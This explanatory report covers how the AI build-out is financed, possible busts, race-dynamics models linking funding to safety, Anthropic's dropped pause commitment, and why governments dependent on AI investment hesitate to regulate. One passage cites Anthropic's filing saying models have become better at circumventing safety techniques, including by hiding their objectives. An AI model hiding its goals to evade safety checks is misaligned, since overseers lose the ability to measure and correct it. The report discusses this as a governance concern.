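# How a boom or bust in AI investment would change the AI race and its governance

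## How the AI build-out is financed, and what kinds of bust are possible

Artificial intelligence (AI) models such as ChatGPT and Claude run on specialized chips, which companies install in large numbers in data centers. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, have ordered far more computing than their sales can yet pay for, and investors make up the difference. The resulting investment wave is one of the largest on record.

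The money funding the AI build-out matters for AI governance, meaning the laws, company policies and international agreements meant to keep AI safe. Funding affects how many developers can compete, how fast they build, and how much a government thinks it would lose by restraining them. A boom, in which money is plentiful and investment keeps growing, affects all three. A bust would too, but its effects would depend on who owes money to whom and what had gone wrong.

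### From investor to chipmaker

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, spends most of the money it gets from investors and customers on compute, the computing power that trains and runs models. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn 2026) reports that in the first half of 2026 the company had revenue of $16.28 billion and spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure to research and develop future models. Together, this spending came to about 75 cents for every dollar of sales, including roughly 60 cents for models that Anthropic had yet to sell.

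Anthropic rents this computing, largely from hyperscalers. Hyperscalers are very large cloud or internet companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet, that pay for data centers mostly with money from their other businesses. Developers also rent from neoclouds, which are smaller companies, such as CoreWeave, that buy AI chips, usually with borrowed money, and lease them out. Hyperscalers also rent from neoclouds when they are short of capacity.

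Most of what a cloud company spends on a data center goes to equipment makers. *Financing the AI Buildout*, a Brookings Institution paper (Van Nieuwerburgh 2026), puts the cost of a 200-megawatt data center campus at roughly $8.2 billion. The building costs $2.2 billion and the extra power supply $0.4 billion. The remaining $5.6 billion buys computing equipment, mainly chips, and Nvidia is the dominant seller of those chips.

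Suppliers then invest some of the money back in their own customers, an arrangement known as circular financing. In 2025 Nvidia agreed to pay OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, a sum for each gigawatt of capacity that OpenAI brought into use, while OpenAI bought Nvidia's chips for that capacity. Sarah West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, cited this deal as an example of circular financing on Hendrix's podcast *What Are the Implications if the AI Boom Turns to Bust?* (2025). Anthropic has similar ties. The announcement of one of its funding rounds, published by the Singaporean state investor GIC, lists $15 billion from hyperscalers and includes the memory-chip makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix among the other investors.

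A supplier may have good reason to invest in a customer it believes in, but part of its sales then depends on its own money. *After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026), a policy report from Vanderbilt University, adds that the largest AI, cloud and chip companies now own parts of each other, so a small problem at one can spread quickly to the rest.

### How much money, and whose

Five hyperscalers (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) had capital expenditure of about $97 billion in 2020. This is spending on long-lived assets, here mainly data centers and their chips. By 2025 the annual figure had passed $400 billion. In March 2026 Ramzanali put their planned spending for the year at about $700 billion. By September Van Nieuwerburgh was projecting more than $800 billion, which would exceed the cash from their operations for the first time. In late November the Associated Press article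 *Why Donald Trump believed he needed to get Jensen Huang back* (Madhani and Rugaber 2026) put the biggest technology firms' data center spending for the year so far at roughly $800 billion.

Van Nieuwerburgh projects $10.3 trillion of investment in the United States from 2025 through 2032, an average of about 3.6 percent of GDP a year. That is a larger share of the economy than Americans invested in canals, railroads or highways during those booms. The projection is based on a pipeline of projects, many of them unbuilt, and the total changes with the assumptions. It was $8.2 trillion in Van Nieuwerburgh's March 2026 draft.

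Hyperscalers now borrow because their profits no longer cover the cost of the build-out. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, described this shift in a January bulletin, *Financing the AI boom: from cash flows to debt* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026). Some of the borrowing is through ordinary bonds. Hyperscalers issued more than $100 billion of them in 2025, according to BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom*.

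The rest of the financing is harder to see. In a common arrangement, a hyperscaler and investment firms set up a special-purpose vehicle, a separate company that exists to own one project. The investors put in some of the capital and the vehicle borrows the remainder. The hyperscaler leases the project from the vehicle and usually keeps only a minority stake in the vehicle. Lenders are willing to lend because the tenant is a hyperscaler, and hyperscalers have excellent credit ratings. OpenAI and Anthropic had no public credit rating when Van Nieuwerburgh wrote his March draft. By renting through hyperscalers, they in effect relied on the larger companies' credit.

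Meta's Hyperion data center, with a planned capacity of about two gigawatts, is the best-known case. Meta first owned the whole project, then sold 80 percent of it. PREA Quarterly (2026), a property investors' magazine, reported that a bond deal with the investment firm Blue Owl raised $27 billion, and that buyers priced the bond as if it were nearly as safe as government debt.

Much of the lending is private credit, meaning loans from investment funds rather than from banks or public bond markets. Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that such funds would supply about $800 billion for hyperscalers' computing needs between 2025 and 2028. The funds manage money for pension plans, life insurers and retirement accounts, so ordinary savers bear much of the risk. The loans also run for many years, while newer chips displace older ones every two or three years.

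Customers' spending on AI must ultimately support the build-out. Hyperscalers earn some of it through their own products. Frontier developers' revenue has grown very fast, though unevenly of late. Anthropic's run rate, which scales up recent sales to a full year, was about $81 billion on October 31, 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026), up $10 billion from a month earlier (钛媒体, *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元*, 2026). OpenAI's run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, almost unchanged in two months and nearly 20 percent below the company's own target, according to press reports summarized in Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). In all of 2025, by Ramzanali's figures, OpenAI's revenue was $13 billion and Anthropic's was $4 billion.

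AI developers remain financially vulnerable despite their growth. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 to a loss of $567 million in the third, on revenue of $17.0 billion, after buying $5 billion of short-term compute. Its future commitments are a larger risk. Anthropic has promised to spend $900.9 billion on purchases and leases, nearly all of them for computing, and expects about half of that to come due before the end of 2030. It must pay much of this even if customers use Claude very little, and many of those customers can cut back or leave at short notice. Any fall in demand would therefore hurt Anthropic first and then the cloud companies that have built for it.

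### A sectoral bust and an economy-wide crash

Ramzanali distinguishes two ways the boom could end. In a sectoral bust, AI investment and share prices collapse, but most of the damage stays within the technology industry. Borrowing becomes more expensive for hyperscalers, so they halt construction, lay off workers and cut research. Neoclouds and builders that depend on hyperscalers' spending go out of business. In an economy-wide crash, the losses spread through credit, wealth and jobs to firms with no connection to AI.

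A bust could lead to a recession in three ways, all covered in a briefing by Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute. One is through household wealth. The richest tenth of American families own roughly 85 percent of the wealth held in shares, and their spending has helped the economy grow. If their shares fall far enough, they will spend less, and the businesses that employ other people will lose sales. Ryan Cummings, a Stanford economist who also took part in Hendrix's podcast, thought a lasting fall of 20 to 40 percent in share prices would probably cause a recession.

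A bust could also reach the wider economy through a halt in construction. Ramzanali cites an estimate that AI-related investment accounted for over 90 percent of the growth in US output in the first half of 2025. If hyperscalers stop building, electricians, construction firms and equipment makers lose work immediately, regardless of how share prices move afterward.

The last route is credit, which Bivens finds by far the hardest to assess. Lenders who lose money on data centers lend less to everyone, and if the losses are large enough, some funds and insurers fail, as happened in 2008. A researcher writing for the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business points out that an investor who holds technology shares, a private credit fund and property debt may think they are diversified, but all three investments may depend on future demand for AI.

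In November 2025, Cummings expected an AI bust to do less harm than the 2008 financial crisis. He argued that most Americans' wealth is in their homes, and that credit froze in 2008 because banks everywhere held assets that fell along with house prices. His point about homes still holds, but his point about lenders is weaker now because the AI industry has since borrowed so much more. Nobody can say how much weaker while so many of the loans are in private funds and special-purpose vehicles. Lost wealth and canceled construction could cause a recession on their own, and hidden losses among lenders could turn it into something like 2008.

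### What could fall, and why

People who speak of an AI bust may mean that share prices fall, that investment falls, or that AI systems stop improving. One can happen without the others. Share prices can change in an afternoon, but investment takes longer to change because companies have signed contracts and half-finished buildings are of little use. A profitable hyperscaler can also keep building through a bad year for its shares. In the autumn of 2026, chip shares fell steeply in the same months that data center spending reached a record.

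The capability of AI systems is even less closely tied to share prices. A trained model does not get worse when its developer's shares fall, and researchers can keep improving models with chips they already have. Releasing a new model also does not always bring in more money. OpenAI's revenue stayed flat when it released GPT-6.2.

The cause of a bust matters as much as its size. Financing could dry up even as the technology kept improving, because investors might decide that returns will come too late or find better ones elsewhere. High interest rates make the second more likely, because they make safe bonds more attractive relative to risky data centers. On December 4, 2026, ten-year US government bonds yielded about 5 percent, and traders saw a roughly 95 percent chance that the Federal Reserve would raise rates again within the week. In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), however,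 the research group Epoch AI studied how Anthropic pays for its expansion and concluded that money was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. But the study dates from August, before the market falls, and Anthropic's fast-growing sales make it a favorable case for that conclusion.

Progress could also stall. If new models were barely better than old ones, customers would have little reason to pay more and developers little reason to order more chips. A true stall would show in revenue at all the leading developers. OpenAI's flat revenue, which press reports attribute to a muted response to GPT-6.2, looks a bit like a stall, but Anthropic's sales rose sharply in October, so customers may have switched to a competitor.

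Limits could also come from safety and politics. A government might block a model after a serious accident, or a developer might judge its own system too dangerous to sell. Towns might also refuse new data centers, and Madhani and Rugaber report that opposition to them is mounting. Investors would then lose money even though the technology worked, perhaps well enough to cause alarm.

The three kinds of bust would affect the AI race differently. After a financing bust, developers would still know how to build better systems and would start again once financing was cheap. After a stall, they would have much less to race for. If the law was the obstacle, investors might wait for it to change or move their money to a country without such a law. An actual bust could easily have more than one of these causes, and people would argue for years about how much each contributed.

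### The market falls of autumn 2026

On November 12, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over extramarital affairs, and AI shares fell sharply. Madhani and Rugaber reported that some economists worried growth would slow if the market kept falling. Huang returned on November 23 after President Trump pressed the company's board, and the broader S&P 500 index rose 4.7 percent that day.

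Anthropic went public during the same weeks, despite the fall in other AI shares. It applied to list its shares on Nasdaq in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26. It filed *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on November 17, and its shares were trading by the end of the month.

The selling resumed in December. On Friday, December 4, after the reports about OpenAI's revenue and news that Nvidia would file its quarterly accounts late, the Nasdaq Composite, a US share index heavy with technology companies, fell 2.4 percent to close at 24,187. The S&P 500 fell 1.5 percent to 7,297, Nvidia fell 7.8 percent, and Oracle reached its lowest price in more than three years. An index of chip companies fell 6.4 percent, while Anthropic rose over 4 percent to a new high, its seventh gain in a row, according to the Chinese business daily 每日经济新闻 in *美股AI产业链，再遭抛售！*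 (2026).

Most shares outside technology held up better, and data center spending had not visibly slowed. US employers cut a net 6,000 jobs in November, when forecasters had expected a gain, but unemployment fell to 4 percent, partly because people had stopped looking for work.

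## How abundant capital speeds the race between AI developers

A developer that stops to make a model safer may lose customers, researchers and investors to a rival that keeps going. Race dynamics are the ways such competition leads developers, or states, to give up safety for speed. Developers would compete even if money were scarce, but plentiful money changes how many compete, how fast they can move, how closely matched they are and how much they lose by delaying.

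### From plentiful money to a faster race

A frontier developer spends billions of dollars on computing for models that are not yet on the market. A newcomer has no sales to cover that cost, so it can compete only if investors fund it for years. Investors did this for Anthropic, which was founded by former OpenAI employees. According to the blogger Dubach, its annual revenue grew from zero to roughly $10 billion in three years. Without this funding, OpenAI would have had one fewer serious rival.

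Most of the money goes to compute. A developer can rent more chips as soon as a cloud company has them, but finding good researchers takes longer. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) makes this point to explain why it studies the price of compute rather than researchers' wages. It also notes that the performance of AI models has tended to improve in a regular way as developers use more compute.

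A lead based on computing power is hard to keep when investors will also fund the company in second place, because anyone with money can rent chips. Customers notice quickly when the gap closes. In April 2026, as both companies prepared to sell shares, Axios' *Anthropic's growing pains mount ahead of OpenAI showdown* (2026) described OpenAI courting software developers frustrated with Anthropic, which was having trouble with quality, pricing, security and a shortage of capacity. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's securities filing, attributes this largely to a period when its models compared less well with its rivals'. Money can also widen a lead if investors back only the leader, but in this boom they have backed several developers at once.

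Investors also expect the companies they fund to grow, especially when they pay a high price. By Dubach's figures, Anthropic's valuation rose from $183 billion in September 2025 to $380 billion in February 2026. The company's contracts are stricter than these expectations, because it has to pay for much of its computing whatever the demand. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that missing certain obligations could put Anthropic in default on others. It might then have to repay debts early and perhaps lose access to computing.

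Some of these obligations last much longer than any model. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (capefearadvisors), a financial newsletter's study of the company's commitments, lists a twenty-year lease on a Kentucky data center campus and describes a separate company that bought Google's chips, leases them to Anthropic and carries about $35 billion of debt. A developer that held back a new model for six months would still owe the rent. Some obligations are easier to end, though. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing under a contract that runs to May 2029, but either side can cancel it on ninety days' notice.

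### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which predates the boom, models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Much of the later work on AI races builds on this model. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works as intended.

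A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds instead, the team gets 1 − e, where e measures how much it minds losing. If e = 0, the team does not care who wins, and if e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D. The leader picks a safety level s, and the follower decides whether to overtake.

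- If the follower lets the leader win, the leader's AI works with probability s, and the follower values that at 1 − e. Its expected payoff is s(1 − e).
- To overtake, the follower has to make up a gap of D, so it must cut its own safety to just below s − D. It then wins, and its expected payoff is about s − D.

Overtaking is worthwhile when s − D is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e. The leader's own payoff from winning is s, so it wants as much safety as it can have without tempting the follower to overtake. It therefore chooses

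s = D/e, or s = 1 if D/e is greater than 1.

If e is 0.8 and the lead is 0.4, the leader's safety level is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. If investors then fund the follower and the lead falls to 0.2, the leader's safety level falls to 0.25, and the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 75 percent. The leader cannot stay at 0.5, because the follower could then win with a safety level just under 0.3. Winning that way would be worth about 0.3 to the follower, compared with only 0.1 for losing.

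Armstrong and colleagues do not discuss debt, but it can be represented in their model as a higher e, because a company that can pay its leases only if it wins has more reason to mind losing. If e rises from 0.5 to 0.8 while the lead stays at 0.4, the leader's safety level falls from 0.8 to 0.5, even though no company has become better at building AI.

New entrants tend to shrink the leading developer's advantage. Armstrong and colleagues model a race in which each team's capability is drawn at random from a fixed range. The average gap between the best team and the second best is a third of that range with two teams and a sixth with five. In their model, extra teams always increase the danger if every team knows every other team's capability, or if no team knows even its own. If each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can reduce the danger when capability counts for much more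 than risk-taking, because only weak teams take large risks and a larger field makes a weak team less likely to win.

The model assumes that teams get their capability by luck and cannot buy more, so the link between funding and the size of the lead is an addition to the model. It also assumes that all teams mind losing equally, that there is one race with one winner, and that no regulator can intervene. Real developers release one AI system after another, and more than one developer can make a profit.

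In the model, safety also has no effect except to slow a team down. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion, *AI arms race*, objected that teams may need some safety to build a system that works, and paying customers make that objection stronger. Nobody knows whether one real developer's lead over another is closer to 0.4 or 0.04. The model is useful for seeing the direction of a funding change's effect, but its percentages are only illustrative.

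### When cheaper compute helps safety and when it harms it

Jensen and colleagues let developers buy their capability. Each developer rents compute at a given price and divides it between performance and safety. Better performance raises its chance of winning, and more safety lowers the chance of a disaster. The two are produced as follows:

performance = B × (compute spent on performance)^β

safety = A × (compute spent on safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

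Here β is how quickly performance grows with compute, and α is how quickly safety does. The important number is θ, which is how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as its performance improves. A and B are constants. Safety is expressed as odds, so a value of 3 means a developer is three times as likely to avoid a disaster as to cause one.

If a developer doubles its compute for both purposes, its safety changes by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). When θ is greater than α/β, that factor is below 1, and the developer ends up less safe even though it spends more on safety. Jensen and colleagues find that in a race between identical developers, cheaper compute likewise lowers safety when θ is greater than α/β and raises it when θ is smaller. If α and β are both 0.5, the dividing line is θ = 1. Doubling both kinds of spending then cuts the odds of avoiding disaster by about 16 percent if θ is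 1.5 and raises them by about 19 percent if θ is 0.5.

A boom in AI investment can lower or raise what a developer pays for compute. When investors or chipmakers cover part of the bill, compute becomes cheaper for the developer they support. But developers with plenty of money also bid against each other for chips, which raises the price.

Nobody has measured θ for frontier models. Jensen and colleagues mention a 2022 study in which models trained to be harmless improved with size about as fast as models trained to be helpful, which is mildly encouraging. They also say researchers know far less about how safety grows with compute than about how performance does. The models in that study were chat systems, and agents that write code and run for days may be much harder to make safe.

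Investors and suppliers support some developers more than others. Jensen and colleagues give Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as an example of a cloud company offering special terms to one customer. In their model, a modest subsidy of this kind often makes things worse, because the recipient uses it to improve performance while its rival is still close enough to compete. A very large subsidy has the opposite effect, because the rival can no longer keep up and the recipient can use its cheap compute for safety rather than speed.

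That second result depends on the prize staying the same size however good the winning system is. In AI, a developer earns more from a better model even without a rival, so a dominant developer would still have a reason to hurry.

The effect of a subsidy also depends on who gets it. If systems become much harder to make safe as they improve, helping the stronger developer is usually better than helping the weaker one, because it takes pressure off the likely winner. Sometimes helping neither is best. If safety and performance conflict only mildly, helping the stronger developer can backfire, because the weaker one cuts corners on safety to keep up.

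In the model, investors can make AI safer by funding the more careful developer in one case, where that developer thinks safety is far harder to achieve than its rival does and only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. Funding the careful developer often fails to make AI safer if it is careful because it thinks a disaster would be worse. The funding then puts pressure on the careless rival, which cuts safety more than the careful developer would have if the rival had received the money. Jensen and colleagues reached these results by solving the model for many combinations of numbers and did not prove them in general. They also kept the number of developers fixed, so their model cannot show what happens when cheap money brings in new ones.

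### Anthropic's dropped commitment to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to put safety before speed. It had made the promise in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules about catastrophic risk published in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development if a model was about to reach a dangerous level of capability and the right safeguards were not ready. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models". This commitment applied regardless of what other developers did.

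Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

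Anthropic still promises to delay in some situations, and these promises closely resemble the model of Armstrong and colleagues. It will delay if it has, or is about to have, an AI model that could greatly speed up AI research and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay will last as long as Anthropic needs to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, but the promise ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic also promises to delay if all competitors with such AI models can show strong safety measures that it has not yet matched. It makes no firm promise to wait in a close race with at least one careless competitor, which is the most dangerous situation in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

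Besides competition, Anthropic (2026) blamed the change on the difficulty of telling whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and on a political climate hostile to regulation. Some safeguards may also be beyond any single company. The research organization RAND considers the strictest security standard it has proposed, which is meant to stop the most capable state hackers, impossible to meet at present. Neither more money for Anthropic nor less money for its rivals would solve these problems.

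But Anthropic did give competition as a reason. It told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, Firstpost reports. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz thought that a newspaper account blaming competitive pressure was oversimplified but not wrong. He added that many outside observers believed Anthropic had broken its word, and that some had stopped trusting any developer's voluntary commitments.

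Anthropic gave up the promise in the month its valuation reached $380 billion, so it was not short of money. This counts against the view that a rich developer will naturally be patient, but it does not prove that the boom caused the decision. Rivals might have advanced quickly on smaller budgets too, and Google, one of the strongest, can pay for much of its research from advertising. But the boom kept the other rivals in the race, and Anthropic said it was worried about rivals.

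### What developers say about commercial pressure

Anthropic's securities filing of October 2026 is useful evidence because a company can face legal action if it misleads investors about its risks. Anthropic tells investors that its success depends largely on having the best frontier models. According to Mills, it warns that capabilities may therefore advance faster than it can develop, test and put in place matching safety measures. The situation Anthropic describes is close to the one in which Jensen and colleagues find that cheap compute does harm.

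Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, points to another passage, in which Anthropic says that models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they follow its intentions "may decline as a result." If so, progress makes safety harder to check as well as harder to achieve. The warnings show that Anthropic's lawyers and managers considered the conflict between speed and safety serious enough to tell shareholders about, but they are not forecasts, since companies list every risk they can think of in these documents.

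In Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic's central plan is to use AI to build better AI, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if this fails. He also concludes that Anthropic will not slow down alone. It will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but it wants its other proposals for slowing development to apply to the whole industry.

Anthropic's leaders say much the same in public. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined the calls for a slowdown in September 2026. In an essay that month, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he warned that a race to the bottom "spurred by commercial incentives" can make AI's risks more acute (Amodei, 2026). Two of his colleagues had proposed a global agreement on slowing development in June, with a way to check that competitors were complying, To Vima reported. The proposal for checks suggests that Anthropic does not expect its rivals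 to wait for it.

*The State of AI* reports that Coxon, who joined Anthropic because of its reputation for safety, considers the company's safety work sincere but hard to protect when competitors are moving. Outside the industry, Martin thought in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that developers' competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely, even after several of their leaders had asked for one.

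Companies can have self-interested reasons for making statements like these. One that wants to go faster can always blame its competitors, and one that wants regulation has a reason to say that it cannot slow down otherwise. Still, Anthropic probably believes what it says about competition, because it gave up a promise that had helped its reputation and took public criticism for doing so.

### The case that money pays for safety

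Safety research needs researchers and compute, so a company with plenty of both can do more of it. In May 2025, Anthropic put in place its policy's stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, which it says it did alone and at a reasonable cost. These safeguards include software that screens users' requests and the model's answers. A poorer company might have found the same cost unreasonable. Dubach describes a related argument, common among Anthropic's defenders, that a developer must succeed commercially at the frontier to influence how other developers there behave.

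A rich company can also afford to lose business. Nolan recounts that Anthropic refused to allow the US government all lawful uses of its models, because these could include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Anthropic kept to its position in the same month that it dropped the commitment to pause. A developer that needed government contracts to meet its next payroll might well have given in.

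Anthropic may also be able to afford a delay. Mowshowitz calculates that it had $131 billion on hand when it filed. Its annualized revenue grew by about $10 billion in October. If growth had stopped for a month and then resumed at the same pace, monthly revenue would have been about $0.8 billion lower from then on. The company could bear that loss for years. The greater danger is that customers would switch to OpenAI during that month and stay there, which cash does little to prevent.

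Not all of that cash is available to fund a slower pace, because Anthropic has promised to spend several times as much on computing in the coming years. Selling shares gives a developer time because the money comes with no fixed repayments. Long leases and borrowed chips remove that time because they require fixed payments, and developers have taken on both in this boom.

Shareholders may have less power to hurry Anthropic than they would an ordinary company. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must legally balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its public purpose, the responsible development of AI. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can choose most of the board, and the founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. These arrangements allow Anthropic to wait but do not require it to. In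 *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, itbb accepts that Anthropic will make sacrifices for its principles, but asks who could make a listed AI company delay a training run.

A shortage of money could be worse for safety than a surplus. A company fighting for survival might keep the engineers who improve its product and dismiss the people who study risks that may never materialize. This is a guess about how managers would behave, but the model of Jensen and colleagues offers some support for it. In their model, if safety grows with compute faster than rising performance undermines it, more expensive compute makes every developer less safe. A developer short of money may also cut corners to catch up with a better-funded rival.

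The argument that money helps a company wait is strongest when the company has cash, few debts and a clear lead. Anthropic's policy suggests that the lead matters most, because the company promises to wait while it is well ahead but makes no such promise based on its wealth. More funding for every developer does not put any of them ahead of the others.

Rivalry between states would also continue if speculative investment ended. Amodei argues that if careful companies do not build the technology, authoritarian governments may end up with it, and that worry does not depend on share prices. *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (Kitson, July 2026) cites a CNBC report that White House restrictions on American developers might help their Chinese competitors. One of the restrictions had delayed Anthropic for two weeks before it received limited permission to release a model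 called Mythos 5.

Private investors now fund an AI build-out that few governments would attempt alone. If investors withdrew and governments funded AI from taxes and military budgets instead, development might slow. But a race between governments has its own dangers, and *AI race*, an Effective Altruism Forum article, lists greater global instability and a higher chance of war between great powers.

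## Why governments that rely on AI investment hesitate to regulate it

A government could ease the pressure on AI developers by passing rules that slow all of them at once. In a boom, however, such rules do the government immediate political harm, because AI investment supports economic growth, construction work, share prices and retirement savings. Investors who expect a new law to reduce profits can sell their shares the same day, and voters may see their savings fall before the next election. The law's main benefit may be preventing an accident, and politicians get little credit for accidents that don't happen.

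### Lindblom's argument

The political scientist Charles Lindblom described the general problem in his book *Politics and Markets* (1977) and his article *The Market as Prison* (1982). In a market economy, private companies decide how much to invest and whom to hire, and a government cannot order them to do more. If a new policy makes investment less profitable, companies invest less, people lose their jobs, and voters blame the government. Politicians expect this, so they drop many reforms before anyone votes on them.

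Lindblom compared the market to a prison because the punishment is automatic. Each company only has to decide that a project is no longer worth the money, without threatening politicians or coordinating with other companies. Lindblom called the resulting influence the "privileged position of business". The essay *Politics is no Match for Business* gives the example of Elon Musk's dealings with the social democratic government of Brandenburg, the German state where Tesla opened a giant factory.

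AI fits the argument well because a few companies make most of the investment. Their share prices also depend on profits that investors expect them to make years from now, so a speech about regulation can move the market before anyone has drafted a law.

But governments do regulate businesses they depend on. American companies follow strict rules on pollution, medicines and workplace safety, and pass much of the cost on to customers. Lindblom himself thought a government could make up for strict rules with financial support, such as guaranteed profits. How far a government holds back from regulating should therefore depend on how much it needs the investment and how likely a rule is to drive that investment away.

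### How much US growth comes from AI

The claim that AI accounts for over 90 percent of US growth comes from Harvard economist Jason Furman. He calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software was 4 percent of US GDP in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92 percent of GDP growth (Fortune, 2025). He added that the economy would probably still have grown without this investment.

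One reason the figure misleads is that it leaves out imports. GDP measures what a country produces:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

Statisticians subtract imports when they calculate GDP because the other items include goods made abroad. Suppose American output grows in a year from $1,000 to $1,020. In the same year, companies increase their spending on data centers by $18, of which $12 pays for chips made in Taiwan. The extra spending equals 90 percent of growth, but $12 of it adds to Taiwan's output and only $6, or 30 percent of growth, adds to American output. Without the extra spending, American output would still have grown by $14.

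Real imports of AI equipment are large enough to greatly change estimates of how much AI investment adds to US growth. Jan Hatzius, the chief economist of Goldman Sachs, thinks it contributed "basically zero" in 2025, according to Gizmodo. In an interview quoted by Futurism, he said that most AI equipment is imported. Morningstar's *5 myths about AI’s economic impact, and what the data actually shows* argues that the zero estimate is incomplete. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis put AI's share of growth at 39 percent for the third quarter of 2025.

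Estimates for early 2026 are closer together. *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note by Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), presents public data for tracking the build-out. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports their estimate that AI spending, after subtracting imports, added 0.73 percentage points to first-quarter growth of 2.1 percent, or about 35 percent of the total. The Econbrowser post *AI Capex and Accounting for US GDP Growth* gives the same economists' figures as 0.63 points out of 1.6, or about 39 percent.

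Knightley (2026), an economist at the bank ING, reached a similar result for the second quarter in *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?* He found that investment in computers and software accounted for 44 percent of growth over the previous year, or 36 percent after subtracting net imports of computers and chips. He rounds this down to about a third because some of the spending has nothing to do with AI.

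The third quarter is harder to interpret. The economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), nearly twice the rate of the quarter before. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, attributed the upward revision from the first estimate of 3.4 percent partly to the AI build-out. But Menzie Chinn calculated in Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) that imports of computers and chips subtracted about as much from growth as investment in computers and software added.

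That quarter may have been unusual. Analysts cited in Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026) estimated that AI equipment imports cut growth by about 1.5 percentage points, and linked the surge in imports to a 15 percent tariff on polysilicon products that was due to start on December 4. Chips that a company stockpiles ahead of a tariff count as imports immediately, but until the company installs them, they count as additions to inventories, which are part of total investment in GDP but not of the computer and software investment that Chinn measured. Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) notes a large increase in inventories that quarter, which fits this explanation. Chinn's calculation also does not separate data center buildings and power stations, which depend much less on imports, from other investment.

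Even an estimate that handles imports correctly does not show how much the economy would have grown without the boom. Data centers compete with other projects for workers and money. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, points out that construction of other business structures has fallen since the start of 2025, and that companies in some areas cannot find construction workers. If AI companies had built less, other companies would probably have built more. The boom may therefore have added somewhat less than a third of the economy's growth.

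### Share prices and household spending

These estimates leave out the effect of share prices, which adds to the dependence. Baker thinks that wages have grown too slowly to explain the rise in consumer spending, and that richer households are probably spending some of their gains from shares. According to Madhani and Rugaber, the boom has also increased the value of Americans' 401(k) retirement accounts.

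Knightley estimates that growth in households' financial assets since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 has added about $500 billion to their spending. Those assets have grown by $33 trillion, though not all of that came from AI, and he assumes that households spend 1.5 cents of each extra dollar. Spread over the whole period, the added spending is about 0.44 percent of GDP. But economists usually treat such a ratio as spending per year, which would make the effect more than three times as large.

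Econbrowser's *"Core GDP" and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026) estimates that a fall of about 7 percent in the S&P 500 between June and December 2026 would have stopped household wealth from growing and reduced GDP growth by about two-thirds of a percentage point. That is nearly as much as the Federal Reserve economists think AI investment added to growth in the first quarter. A government worried about growth therefore has reason to worry about AI share prices even if companies don't cancel any data centers.

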